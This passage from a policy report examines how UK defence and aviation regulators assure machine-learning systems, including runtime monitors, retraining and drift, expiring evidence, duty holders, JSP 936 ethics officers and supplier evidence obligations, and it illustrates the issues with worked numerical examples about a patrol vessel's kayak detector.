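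Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023), in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, examined what current aviation practice would require of this design. If the monitor, switch and backup together need level A, three conditions apply:

1. The learned function must itself reach at least level C, and designers can claim this reduction from A only once in the whole design.
2. The monitor must correctly detect every failure of the learned function in all operating conditions.
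3. No failure of the learned function may cause the monitor to fail.

They think engineers could meet the third condition by separating the two parts, but are unsure whether anyone can meet the others. The second seems the hardest to meet. It is realistic for the cargo aircraft because a dangerous path is easy to define, but a monitor for the patrol vessel's camera would have to detect whether there was a kayak in the image, which is the original problem. Fenn and colleagues point out that many monitors for unfamiliar inputs are themselves learned, so they need the kind of evidence they were supposed to make unnecessary.

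A simpler monitor can check the conditions instead of the answer. For example, a light sensor could switch off the vessel's detector in strong glare. This works only for conditions the team already knows are a problem.

The backup also needs evidence. If the monitor often rejects good paths, the cargo aircraft will spend much of its time climbing out of valleys, which wastes fuel in peacetime and could expose it to enemy radar in war. The team therefore has to measure how often false alarms occur and show that the switch from network to autopilot is safe at any point in the flight.

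### Why testing is not enough, and what to do without a standard

The Military Aviation Authority considers it infeasible to test either AI or complex conventional software in all foreseeable conditions. It therefore regards testing as "no substitute for appropriate development assurance", which is the planned work throughout a project to find and correct errors. Tests of the cargo aircraft might cover 500 valleys. Development records can help to show whether success in those valleys is likely to extend to others. For example, the records might show that none of the training data included overhead cables.

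The FAA puts more emphasis on the finished product. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it worries that the draft international standard for machine learning concentrates on development processes. It wants applicants to set requirements for the trained model, including its expected error and how much small changes in input alter its output, and then show that the deployed system meets them.

The FAA has a point, because learned systems lack the track record that makes process evidence persuasive, but the tests are still incomplete. Since both kinds of evidence have gaps, the MAA seems right that applicants should acknowledge that the model may behave anomalously and protect the aircraft from that behaviour.

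When no suitable standard exists, the MAA allows an applicant to seek approval by arguing in the aircraft's safety case from basic regulatory principles, using evidence from trials, tests and analysis. The applicant must then keep looking for counter-evidence in service. For the cargo aircraft, the operator could log every dangerous path that the monitor rejects. If the safety case predicted one per 1,000 hours and the log shows 12 in the first 2,000 hours, chance is very unlikely to explain the difference, and the safety case is wrong about the network.

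Military aviation also has a permission called a Clearance with Limited Evidence. In its 2026/27 programme, the Military Aviation Authority plans to investigate when these clearances should expire and who should authorise one for a whole system. The Authority doesn't connect them with AI, but an expiry date would help prevent a temporary allowance for missing evidence from becoming permanent.

### The unfinished standard and the European guidance

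The standard that applicants are waiting for has two numbers, ED-324 and ARP6983, because two bodies are writing it together. EUROCAE, which produces technical standards for European aviation, and SAE International, an American engineering organisation, formed a joint committee in 2019. In August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's presentation to the FAA, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025).

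It missed that date, and EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's web page, still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. Supporting material, including worked examples, is due in June 2027. The title included the words "Process Standard" in EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025), but now has "Development and Assurance considerations" instead. The new wording doesn't necessarily mean weaker rules, since the title of DO-178C, the established standard for aircraft software, also begins with "Software Considerations".

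The draft describes a W-shaped process. In the first V, a team sets requirements, prepares data, trains a model and verifies it. In the second, the team installs the model on the aircraft's hardware and checks that it still performs as well there. The presentation limits the first issue to models that learn from labelled data and do not adapt in service, up to level C. It leaves out information security, a serious omission for defence because an enemy may tamper with the data or try to deceive the model.

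Level C is also the minimum Fenn and colleagues give for a learned function behind a level A monitor. Once published, ED-324 could therefore give applicants a recognised way to meet the first of the three conditions, but they would still have to show that the monitor catches every failure.

EASA's guidance is further advanced, although military aircraft are outside EASA's legal powers and the MAA only asks applicants to consider it. The 2025 notice cites Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper, from March 2024, which was written for AI that assists people or works with them under supervision. Its central idea is "learning assurance", meaning systematic work to find and correct errors in the learning process so that the model meets its requirements and copes with new inputs. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will initially accept no learned components at levels A or B, and that it will not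 lower a component's level simply because the component is part of a larger system.

In June 2026, after the MAA had cited the guidance, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 3, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation with little or no human involvement. Consultation closed in August. EASA had also proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 and planned a second proposal for 2026, according to the aviation news report *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (AIN, 2025).

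### Whether restricted roles avoid the problem

A critic could complain that the MAA has kept AI out of the jobs where weak evidence matters instead of solving the problem. Those may be the jobs where AI would save the most lives. Helicopter pilots can lose sight of the ground when their rotors blow up dust, and a learned system might detect the ground through the dust better than any conventional one. Calling that system an adviser would not make it less critical, because a pilot blinded by dust can't check the advice.

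The usual argument for restricted use is that it lets evidence build up. The FAA plans to start with narrow, less critical functions and expand as confidence grows, and AIN reports that EASA's proposal encourages "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas". Some evidence, such as how the model performs with dirty lenses and tired crews, can come only from use in service.

How well this reply works depends on the failure rate the next role requires. Suppose 100 aircraft with the same unchanged model each fly 500 hours a year, or 50,000 hours in total. To support a claim of at most one dangerous error in 100,000 hours, they would need to fly about 300,000 hours without a dangerous error, which would take six years. Supporting a claim of at most one in a billion hours would take about 60,000 years. Restricted service can therefore justify a move to a moderately critical role, but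 the most critical roles also need a monitor or some other evidence.

If pilots ignore the altitude adviser's bad suggestions, hours flown without an accident are evidence of the pilots' judgement rather than the adviser's reliability. The operator therefore has to log every recommendation, including those nobody followed, and compare it with the correct answer. Pilots may also stop checking after 1,000 good recommendations. The adviser's role would then be more critical than the one the regulator approved, without anyone having decided to change it.

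The restrictions are still justified. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of an American research project that ran from 2021 to 2024, describes continuing uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence. A regulator that approved them for critical roles anyway would be risking lives without adequate evidence that they were safe. The weakness in the MAA's approach is that neither notice explains how much successful service would justify a more critical role. An applicant who wants one should therefore agree at the start which errors the operator will count, over how many hours, and how many errors would end the attempt.

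## Keeping evidence valid after a model or its setting changes

Evidence from years of service can be combined only if the system stays the same. A test result applies to one model, in one system, under stated conditions. If the patrol vessel's detector misses no craft in 598 staged encounters, that result applies to one set of weights, one camera and computer, and the waters used for the test. When any of these changes, someone has to work out which evidence still applies.

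| Change | Evidence that still counts | What to repeat or add | JSP 936 paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Hazard analysis, safety requirements, checks on unchanged data | Performance tests in every condition | 172, 181 |
| Learning in service | The same, with tests of the original version as a baseline | Tests of each version that the learning produces, or of the limits on its learning | 135, 181 |
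| Drift in the environment | Miss rates for craft and conditions that look the same as before | The overall miss rate, and tests on whatever is new | 179, 180 |
| New computer | Recordings and their labels | A replay of the recordings, and timing tests | 175, 176 |
| New camera | Hazard analysis and most safety requirements | New recordings and tests, and probably retraining | 175, 176 |
| Use outside the ODD | Tests of how the vessel behaves outside its ODD | Performance tests in the new conditions | 171, 177 |

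### Retraining

The UK Ministry of Defence requires tests of both new and existing behaviour after any update. Tests of existing behaviour include regression tests, which rerun cases that an earlier version passed. One purpose is to detect catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old ability while learning a new one.

Further training can make a detector worse at finding objects it could already find, because it uses the same weights for all of them. If developers continue training it on 20,000 new images of motorboats, each step adjusts the weights to reduce errors on motorboats. If those images contain no kayaks, the loss doesn't penalise a step that makes kayaks harder to find. Mixing in old images usually reduces the problem but doesn't rule it out.

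In this invented example, the old and new versions process recordings of the same 4,000 encounters with craft that radar missed:

| Craft | Encounters | Old version missed | New version missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorboats | 2,000 | 14 | 2 |
| Dinghies | 1,500 | 4 | 1 |
| Kayaks | 500 | 1 | 8 |
| All | 4,000 | 19 (0.48%) | 11 (0.28%) |

The new version is more accurate on average and comfortably meets the 0.5% limit, but its miss rate for kayaks has risen from 0.2% to 1.6%. Suppose every miss led to a collision, and that one in ten collisions with motorboats and dinghies were fatal, but nine in ten with kayaks. Expected fatal collisions in these encounters would rise from 2.7 to 7.5, even though there would be fewer collisions in total.

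Chance is unlikely to explain the new version's extra missed kayaks. If it missed the same kayak as the old version and seven others, the two versions disagreed on seven kayaks. If they were equally good at finding kayaks, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either version, so the probability of all seven favouring the old one would be 1/2⁷, or 0.8%. Any of the three types of craft could have looked worse by chance, and allowing for this raises the probability to only about 2%.

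The team should therefore keep the old version while the developers train another on data with more kayaks. Bloomfield and colleagues expect regression tests to show that a retrained component performs at least as well as its predecessor. They also recommend checking how the change affects the rest of the system, since a modified model may need additional protection.

The developers now know which kayaks the network missed, so they need new recordings to support a claim about the next version's miss rate. The old recordings can still show whether the next version fails to detect something the earlier one detected.

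Retraining can also make operators' experience outdated. A remote operator who has learned to look out for motorboats at dusk may not know that kayaks are now the model's weak point. The ministry requires teams to involve users in testing, including after retraining (paragraph 122).

### Learning in service

If a detector learns in service, it changes without anyone releasing a new version. If the detectors on 20 vessels each learn from the craft they encounter, the fleet will soon carry 20 different networks, and tests of one will be weak evidence about the others. The ministry recommends planning how to control this learning, and requires procedures that keep a modified AI's behaviour acceptable. The Military Aviation Authority is more wary of adaptive systems and prefers models that stay fixed after training.

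The vessels could instead collect images without learning from them. A team on shore would then train, test and distribute one new version of the network. The fleet would adapt more slowly, but the team would have only one network to test.

If a vessel has to adapt at sea, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest defining acceptable limits for the parameters that change and monitoring performance continually. For example, the software might lower the detector's alert threshold from 0.6 to 0.4 in haze. Within that range, misses are most frequent at 0.6 and false alarms at 0.4, so testing those two values shows the highest rate of each error. Limits on millions of weights would be much less useful, because nobody can test every combination within them.

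### New computers and cameras

A team that has demonstrated an AI's performance on one system and wants to use it on another must analyse, understand and mitigate the differences between the two systems. The team must also demonstrate that performance is still satisfactory after a substantive change to the host system, such as a new processor or operating system.

When the model moves to a new computer, the team can replay old recordings and compare the outputs. Some processors save power by storing each weight as one of 256 values. If the weights range from −1 to 1, those values are about 0.008 apart, so a weight of 0.003 is rounded to zero. Rounding usually has little effect on the outputs, but it might lower the model's score for a faint kayak below the alert threshold, and a replay could show this.

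The team needs new recordings if it changes the camera, because the existing ones show only what the old camera captured. It also needs new recordings if it moves the detector to a taller ship, where the camera points down at boats that used to appear against the horizon.

The consequences of an error can change as well. A false detection causes an unnecessary turn on the patrol vessel, but the same error could be much more dangerous on a warship that fires warning shots at approaching boats. In paragraph 174, the ministry recommends making sure that the AI works in its wider context, which may mean assessing its effect on rules of engagement.

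### Drift and monitoring

The environment can change while the equipment stays the same. Suppose that a hire company opens near the patrol area and its hydrofoil boards soon make up 10% of the craft that radar misses. The network misses 5% of these boards and 0.2% of other craft, so its overall miss rate is

0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.68%

which is above the limit. The evidence about other craft is still valid, so the team needs new tests only on the boards. But if salt had slowly clouded the lens, every craft would look different and all the old miss rates would be in doubt.

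The UK Ministry of Defence requires teams to define the approved ODD clearly and to monitor the environment often enough to keep the system within it. Fog can form in ten minutes, so an hourly visibility check could leave the detector running in fog for most of an hour. A yearly traffic survey might be enough to detect a gradual change in the types of craft. That survey needs a data source other than the vessel's own detector, which may miss the new craft.

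Teams must also monitor performance, which is difficult when neither radar nor the camera detects a craft. One partial solution is to check whether the network marks craft that radar has already found. If the vessel passes ten of these a day, it gets 300 checks a month, and a network that misses 0.5% of them will miss 1.5 a month on average. The team could investigate whenever the network misses five or more. The table shows how often that would happen:

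| True miss rate | Expected misses per month | Chance of five or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.5 | 2% |
| 1% | 3 | 18% |
| 2% | 6 | 71% |

With one vessel, a fourfold increase would therefore probably show up within a month or two, but a doubling would take more than five months on average to detect. Pooling results from several vessels would be faster. However, craft that radar can find may also be easier for the camera to spot, so the check could miss a problem with the craft that matter most. For important or risky decisions, the ministry recommends that an expert also check the output. An analyst could review a sample of recordings for craft that both sensors missed.

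The ministry also recommends that ordinary operating procedures cover risks from the use of AI. For the detector, the procedures could specify how often to clean the lens and when to switch the detector off.

### Use outside the ODD

Tests within the ODD are weak evidence of accuracy outside it. A commander might still need to send the vessel into ice, where nobody has tested the detector. For equipment in general, the UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Element 7* (2026) recommends updating the risk assessment before planned use beyond the limits of the safety case. The commanding officer should also have written permission from the chain of command or the duty holder. This permission makes clear who has accepted the risk, but it does not improve the detector's ability to find boats among ice.

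Teams must demonstrate in advance that the AI behaves safely when it receives inputs from outside its ODD, and this evidence is still useful when the setting changes. If tests showed the vessel slows down and alerts its operator when the camera's view becomes unfamiliar, the commander can take this into account, provided the tests included something like ice.

### The duty to track changes

Under JSP 815 Element 4, the Ministry of Defence requires its organisations to assess, approve and document every significant change to equipment or ways of working before they make it. Expectation 4.6 covers tracking changes and managing the risks they bring, and Expectation 4.7 covers maintaining safety cases. In Element 7, the ministry recommends keeping a safety case consistent with the equipment's current configuration and updating it whenever there is a "material change" to the equipment's design,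 operation, risk profile or how people understand it. It also recommends reviewing the safety case at least every two years.

The eight missed kayaks show that retraining can change a network in important ways even when its code stays exactly the same. Element 7 does not define a material change, so a hurried team might see the same code and decide that nothing important has changed.

Drift is harder to manage under these rules because nobody decides to make the change, so nobody asks for approval. The UK Ministry of Defence's *SMP13. In-Service Safety Management System* (2021), a procedure for equipment in use, lists modifications, a change in use, new legislation and disposal as occasions for reviewing the safety arrangements, but not a change in the environment. A separate policy clause, the ministry's *5.2. Change Management* (2021), requires teams to manage new or increased risks from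 changes to the operating environment as well as to the product.

If the network misses five craft in a month when the safety case predicts one or two, people's understanding of the risk has changed, even though the equipment has not. Because Element 7 refers to understanding, the team should then review the safety case without waiting for the two-year deadline.

### Evidence that expires

Evidence may stop being valid before anyone declares a change. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) identifies eight assumptions behind established testing methods, and one is that evidence stays valid until then. Agentic AI systems pursue a goal over many steps and choose which tools and sources to use. Command and control is the work of directing military forces.

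Richard and colleagues screened 26 documents, mostly from the United States, the UK and NATO, and extracted 240 testing and evaluation practices. They worked out what each practice assumes about the system under test, compared these assumptions with seven properties of agents, and searched for methods that could fill the gaps. They also interviewed about a dozen experts. The results fall into four areas:

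| Area | Assumptions that agents weaken | Narrower claims to support with evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Specifying the system | 1. Testers can divide its behaviour into classes and sample them. 2. Testers can specify its inputs in advance. 3. Its connections to tools and other systems are fixed before use. | 1. People rely on the agent only in a defined role and context. 2. Evaluators can recognise an unsafe plan even if the final answer looks acceptable. 3. Software checks high-consequence actions against rules before the agent takes them. |
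| Stability | 4. Repeated trials are independent samples of a stable process. 5. Evidence stays current until someone declares a change. 6. The objective stays fixed. | 4. Evaluators can distinguish a change in behaviour from ordinary variation. 5. They can trace its cause and judge whether it is justified. 6. Authorised corrections reach all the affected information in time. |
| Combining components | 7. Tests of a component predict how it behaves in the whole system. | 7. Evaluators have tested the assembled system and can explain how it differs from its parts. 8. They can observe and test what agents pass to one another. 9. They can trace failures and the spread of errors. 10. They can detect new capabilities or goals that emerge from the combination. |
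| Human supervision | 8. An operator understands the system and has the authority and time to intervene. | None, because the review did not cover the necessary human-factors methods. |

The fifth assumption fails in their example of an agent that maintains a picture of ships at sea. When one officer relieves another, the agent passes on its own inferences from earlier sightings without distinguishing them from the sightings. These inferences affect what the agent does next, but its software version has not changed, so nothing prompts anyone to test it again.

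Richard and colleagues infer these weaknesses from documents and have not tested an agent in military use. They had no access to classified programmes, which may have solved some of the problems. Their ten claims describe what future evidence should establish, and many of the methods that might provide that evidence are still unproven in command and control.

The review excludes classical machine learning, including detectors like the patrol vessel's, so only part of it applies here. A network with fixed weights and no memory gives repeatable results and cannot change its own objective. But evidence about it can still go out of date as sea conditions change, and tests of the camera alone can be a poor guide to how the whole vessel performs. The fourth claim also applies, because the team must distinguish a real decline in performance from a month of poor results due to chance.

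One proposed method is to keep a frozen copy of the approved system, feed it a sample of live inputs, and compare its behaviour with that of the system in service. This can reveal changes in an agent's memory or in a retrained detector. It cannot detect drift in the environment when the detector has not changed, because both copies will make the same mistakes.

Where evidence is impossible to obtain, Richard and colleagues propose managing the remaining uncertainty with expiry conditions and an assigned owner. This idea seems even easier to apply to the detector, because the team can express some conditions as numbers. Its claim to miss no more than 0.5% of craft might expire on the earliest of these:

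- 12 months after the last full test
- a month in which the network misses five or more of the 300 craft used as checks
- a new type of craft reaching 5% of local traffic
- any change to the weights, camera or computer

The vessel's duty holder could own the claim. When the claim expires, a lower speed limit would apply until the duty holder accepts new evidence. Without this fallback, the duty holder might have to choose between withdrawing the vessel during an operation and extending the deadline without evidence.

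With a limit of five misses, an unchanged detector would still have about a 20% chance of triggering the second condition at least once in a year. A higher limit would cause fewer false alarms but detect real problems later. Richard and colleagues consider how to choose such thresholds a main unresolved question.

### Updating quickly

Frequent reassessment conflicts with the need for speed. In *Software-Defined Defence*, Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) call this the "lifecycle paradox", because armed forces keep large platforms for decades but may need to update software within days and AI models within hours. JSP 936 also requires risk management to keep pace with AI development. Testing the detector takes 30 days at sea, so a team that released a new version every month would be testing continuously.

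Sofia and colleagues, of the Munich research institute fortiss, recommend incremental certification, in which engineers re-evaluate only the parts of the safety argument that a change affects. This suits software with separate modules, where, for example, the camera tests remain valid after a programmer changes the formula for a safe passing distance. But retraining the network can alter its output for any image, so all the performance evidence needs checking. Incremental certification therefore saves less work on the network, which may be the part that changes most often. Sofia and colleagues expect demonstrations of the approach between 2027 and 2029.

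Delaying an update also has risks, because the old version may have a critical flaw. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend weighing this danger against that of updating. They also suggest a phased roll-out. The fleet could install a new detector on two of its 20 vessels, with human lookouts on board. If each vessel tracked ten craft a day by radar, the two would provide 600 checks in a month. The other 18, still using the old detector, could slow down near hydrofoil boards. Operators would need to know which version each vessel carried, since the two versions would have different weaknesses.

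### Approving versions or approving a process

A regulator could approve each version separately, or approve a process that lets the team make certain changes without further approval. Richard and colleagues mention change control plans, which take the second approach, and cite US Food and Drug Administration guidance on medical devices.

When a regulator approves a single version, the evidence covers that version's results in each condition, a comparison with its predecessor, and tests on the vessel's own hardware. A plan for changing the detector might let the team add images of familiar craft, as long as the camera, ODD and alert threshold stayed the same. To approve the plan, the regulator would need evidence that these limits were sensible, that the tests would stop a bad version, and that the fleet could quickly return to the old one. The team would still test every version, but the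 regulator would not review each result before release.

A team can check its tests by deliberately making bad versions of the model, for example by removing kayaks from the training data. If the tests reject all of 59 independently produced bad versions, the team can be 95% confident that the tests let through fewer than 5% of versions with that kind of fault. The tests might still miss faults that nobody thought to create.

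Repeated updates also create more opportunities for a bad version to pass. A network just above the 0.5% limit has a 5% chance of passing a test of 598 encounters. If the team tested ten such networks, each on new encounters, the chance that at least one would pass is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

To keep this below 5% over ten updates, the team would need to test each update on about 1,058 encounters without a miss. Each version would then need more testing under the approved process than a single approval would require.

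With the conservative Bayesian method, a good record could reduce testing to 187 encounters per version. But the team would first have to show that eight earlier versions each had a miss rate below 0.1%. That would take about 24,000 encounters without a miss, 40 times as many as one ordinary approval requires. For the detector, approving a process would reduce paperwork long before it reduced the number of days spent testing at sea.

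The ministry's rules are compatible with both approaches. JSP 936 requires procedures for controlling modifications but does not specify whether someone must approve every version. Element 4 requires approval before any significant change, while Element 7 allows for changes that the existing safety case can accommodate. A safety case could therefore define the permitted retraining and the tests each version must pass, including versions from a supplier. A new camera or an unfamiliar type of craft would fall outside those limits and need separate approval.

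## Who judges the evidence, and who has to supply it

The person who approves a change to the patrol vessel's detector depends on evidence that someone else produced. The company that trained the network knows most about its faults, but also wants to sell it. The officer who sends the vessel to sea may never have seen a training image, yet is accountable if the vessel hits a kayak. UK defence puts several people between the company and the officer.

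### One decision, from supplier to regulator

Suppose the supplier delivers the detector with results from 598 staged encounters, in which it missed no craft.

| Who | Task | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Builds the detector and provides evidence about it | Hands over the network, the test report and the data records |
| Delivery team | Buys the vessel and assembles its safety case | Combines the supplier's results with those for the radar and steering |
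| Independent assessor | Looks for errors and gaps | Notices that only 12 of the 598 encounters took place at night |
| Risk owner | Decides whether to accept a risk | As head of the programme, accepts the vessel for daylight use only |
| Duty holder | Answers personally for risks to life from using the vessel | As commander of the squadron, decides when it sails and under what limits |
| Regulator | Checks that the others follow safety regulations | Asks the commander what evidence supported the decision |

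Twelve encounters without a miss show, with 95% confidence, only that the miss rate at night is below about 22%. The vessel depends on the detector in two encounters a year. If one of those happens at night, then at a 22% miss rate the vessel could hit a craft every four or five years, while the target is one collision in 100 years. The delivery team could stage another 598 encounters, which would take 30 nights. A commander who needs night patrols sooner could put lookouts on board or ask a more senior duty holder to accept the risk.

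"Risk owner" is a wider term than "duty holder" because it also covers risks to money, security or the mission. For risks to life in service, the same person may be both. The regulator does not accept the risk for either of them.

Many British military projects have a delivery team from Defence Equipment and Support (DE&S), the ministry's main buying organisation. Guidance from DE&S (2022) allows a senior safety specialist to advise the duty holder and to give the organisation's final signature before a major system enters service. DE&S (2024) also expects an unbroken chain of delegation letters from its chief executive to everyone with delegated safety responsibility. After an accident, investigators could use the letters to find out who was responsible for what.

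### Safe to operate and operate safely

The ministry introduced duty holders after Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry into the Nimrod accident found that three organisations had shared the work on a bad safety case. A named duty holder has more reason to check the evidence than a committee whose members each assume somebody else has done it.

DE&S's *S&EP Leaflet 09 2015* (2024) requires duty holders wherever operating a platform, running a significant exercise or carrying out a non-standard activity creates a credible and reasonably foreseeable risk to life, including the lives of the public. The three tiers are delivery, operating and senior duty holders. The delivery duty holder is closest to the activity, and the senior duty holder answers to the Secretary of State. For some activities, the Ministry of Defence (2026) also uses the title Executive Duty Holder, which a person holds only by formal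 appointment. The Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Annex E* (2026) requires letters that delegate responsibility for risk to life to follow this system.

Duty holders rely on two separate judgements: that the equipment is safe ("safe to operate") and that competent people are using it properly ("operate safely"). Spayne, Lacey and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?*, compare this with civilian driving, where a car needs a roadworthiness certificate and its driver needs a licence. In the Royal Navy, equipment and platform authorities defend the safety case for a ship or weapon and obtain certification from the Naval Authority, which sets the technical rules. Training authorities make sure people are qualified, and the commanding officer makes sure they follow their training. DE&S's *SEP Leaflet 17 2023* (2025) lists several titles for the person accountable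 for "operate safely", including duty holder, lead user and head of establishment.

The armed forces sometimes have to depart from safety rules for military gain. Spayne and colleagues explain that a commanding officer can accept the minor risks of doing so but must refer major ones to more senior duty holders. In an emergency, a commanding officer may deliberately break a rule without permission if the breach is justifiable, but is then accountable however great the risk to life.

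This arrangement assumes that somebody knows roughly how much safety they are giving up. A commander who sends the patrol vessel out at night to rescue a crew can weigh the risk of one collision every five years against the lives at stake. If nobody had counted the night encounters, the commander would believe the risk was one collision every 100 years and would not know there was any extra risk to authorise.

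### Decisions that neither judgement covers

Spayne and colleagues illustrate the problem for AI with a fire on a warship. A simple alarm sounds when it detects smoke. A more elaborate one follows a table of rules, such as sounding the alarm and starting the spray when there is both heat and smoke. In the third version, an AI model trained on millions of human examples takes into account the crew's position, a leaking fuel valve and the enemy's activity. It predicts that the engineers near the fire can neither put it out nor escape in time, so it seals them in the compartment and floods it with gas, which kills them but saves the ship.

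An equipment authority could show that the valves close on command, and a training authority could examine a chief engineer on when to close them. Spayne and colleagues argue that neither authority is equipped to judge the data used to train a model to make that decision. Training authorities know how to train people but not how to validate data sets. Equipment authorities usually certify software by integrity level, which Spayne and colleagues consider unsuitable for a model whose decisions are hard to predict.

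The research included 20 interviews with people from the ministry and industry. Most participants confused automated systems, which follow defined rules, with autonomous ones, which is a useful warning for anyone writing requirements. The conclusion about the two kinds of authority, however, comes from the researchers' reasoning and literature review. The interviews did not measure how well either authority can assess training data.

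Spayne and colleagues propose a third category, "safe to operate itself safely", for systems that take over decisions from people. It supplements the other two categories, because the ship still needs sound valves and trained engineers. Early in development, the team would ask whether the task needs autonomy. Specialists would then examine the training data, software, surrounding systems and environment. A system that passed would get interim accreditation for a particular environment, and full accreditation only after extensive safe use. Accreditation could be withdrawn at any time.

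The skills gap seems real, but closing it may not require a third category. The patrol vessel's detector has fixed weights and one narrow task, so an argument about its data fits in the ordinary safety case for equipment, if the equipment authority employs someone who can assess it. The Military Aviation Authority took a similar view in 2025 when it described AI as conceptually the same as other ways of developing a system. The third category makes more sense for the warship's AI, which trades some lives against others as a commander might.

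Full accreditation could also take a long time. If 20 patrol vessels each had two encounters a year that depended on the detector, the fleet would need about 15 years to reach 598 such encounters. Interim accreditation would then be the norm, and the team would still need staged tests to justify it.

In 2024 Spayne and colleagues were still validating their model through interviews with duty holders, commanding officers, developers and others. *Operating itself safely* (Spayne, Lacey and colleagues, 2025), a longer version, applies the idea to a weapon whose own software decides when to fire. Cranfield University's project page, *Safe to operate itself safely*, gives an end date of June 2026 but still describes workshops that are testing the framework before publication, and reports no results from them. According to Defence IQ's *Peter Spayne*, Spayne has left the Navy and founded a consultancy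 that helps organisations adopt AI and autonomy. This gives Spayne a commercial interest in the framework, which makes independent tests of it more important.

### Ethical approval and safety approval

The Responsible AI Senior Officers, whom the ministry appoints under JSP 936, belong to a separate approval system. They make sure their organisations can manage the ethical risks of AI, such as bias or a lack of human control. Duty holders decide whether to accept a risk to life from a particular activity.

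The two systems also assign decisions to different people. Under JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence rates the ethical risk that remains after controls. An organisation can approve minor and moderate risks itself. Major and severe risks go to a defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments, and critical ones go to the Second Permanent Secretary or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. Software that ranks candidates for promotion could need approval at the top of the ministry without endangering anyone's life. The patrol vessel's detector might have a moderate ethical rating and still need a senior duty holder to accept the risk of a fatal collision.

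JSP 936 blurs this distinction in places. When an AI system moves from one organisation to another, the new Responsible AI Senior Officer must "understand and accept the risk of using the product", which sounds like a duty holder's job. Yet these officers are not responsible for assuring individual systems. A busy team could take the officer's acceptance to mean that somebody had checked the detector's miss rate. JSP 936 does require a statement of who is responsible for each agreed use of a system, and that statement should name the duty holder separately.

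The ministry's outside advisers on AI ethics seem to have noticed that the officers get most of the attention. In the Ministry of Defence's *Minutes of 11th EAP meeting* (2025), they suggest publishing case studies showing who else makes decisions.

By October 2025, 17 organisations had nominated an officer, including the Defence Safety Authority. Over half had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, and some had working-level officers who could escalate problems. Others relied on technical experts who supported the officer alongside their main jobs. The UK Ministry of Defence says in its 2025 report on the officers that their statements show each organisation its current position.

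The wording of JSP 936 also predates Defence Reform, which the government announced in a written statement to the UK Parliament in April 2025. JSP 936 assigns duties to "Top Level Budget" organisations, the ministry's large spending units at the time, rather than to the four Defence Areas. The 17 officers work for "component organisations". If the detector's ethical risk is moderate, JSP 936 places oversight at Top Level Budget level, and the team has to work out whether that now means the Royal Navy or the whole Armed Forces Area.

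### What suppliers owe

JSP 936 covers suppliers in paragraphs 198 to 204.

| Paragraph | What the ministry asks for | Strength | For the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 198 | As much confidence in AI from outside as in AI made for the ministry | Must | A bought network has to meet the same 0.5% limit. |
| 199 | Direct suppliers understand defence security, policy and operations | "Essential" | The supplier knows that an enemy may try to disguise a boat. |
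| 200 | Proof that the supplier is competent for the intended use | Must | The supplier shows that it has safety engineers and suitable processes. |
| 201 | Arguments that third-party software and data have not undermined confidence | Must | The supplier explains why it trusts a free network that it adapted. |
| 202 | Provenance of all training and test data, including the ministry's own | Must | Records show who filmed and labelled each image. |
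| 203 | Contract terms that consider lasting access to data, algorithms and models, with clear ownership | Should | The Navy can retrain the network if the supplier closes. |
| 204 | A check on foreign export controls that covers data and models | Should | The team knows whether another government could block an update. |

JSP 936 gives instructions to the ministry's own staff, so a company owes this evidence only if its contract requires it. The ministry's standard conditions are little help because they cover patents, designs and technical documents but, as CSIS points out, were not designed for training data or model weights. A team that relied on them might get full drawings of the camera but no right to the images that trained the network. Paragraph 203 also uses only "should" for lasting access, so a team could leave it out of the contract without breaking a compulsory rule.

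CSIS recommends standard clauses for each kind of AI asset. It also suggests escrow, in which a neutral third party keeps copies of the data, weights and settings in case the supplier fails or refuses access. Somebody should try to rebuild the model from those copies while the supplier is still in business, because a missing file may be impossible to replace later.

### Why evidence is missing

Some suppliers have the evidence but will not share it. A small company's data set and training methods may be its most valuable property, and it may fear that a competitor will get them. One compromise is to let an assessor inspect the records on the company's premises. Without taking any images away, the assessor could then confirm that the training set included kayaks at night. A contract can require this if the team asks before signing it.

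In other cases the supplier doesn't have the evidence either. A company that adapts an open-source network may know how it retrained the network but not which images the original developers used. If nobody kept a record of those images, no contract clause can make the supplier produce one. CSIS wants suppliers to disclose any large general-purpose model inside their product, the other third-party components and the countries where the system runs. The ministry would then at least know which evidence is missing, and could plan more tests or choose another supplier.

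Secrecy can also prevent the ministry from telling a supplier where a system will operate, as with the refuelling tanker. Independent testers have the same problem. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) found that companies offering to assess AI often have limited access to training data and to details of how the armed forces will use a system. A tester who doesn't know about the night patrols has no reason to object to a test with only 12 night encounters.

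The ministry's data may not be usable even when secrecy rules allow sharing. The House of Commons Defence Committee's *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* (2025) reports that defence collects large amounts of data, much of it not ready for AI. Contractors and allies hold some of the useful data, which makes it harder to find and share. Labelling sensitive images requires people with security clearance, so it is slow and expensive. The ministry admitted in its AI strategy that it too often discards data.

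### Whether the judges know enough

In JSP 936 the UK Ministry of Defence acknowledges that it had no set competency profiles for AI roles when it published the document. Leaders must make sure that their staff are competent, and bring in outside support where they are not. But a leader who knows little about machine learning may not realise that help is needed.

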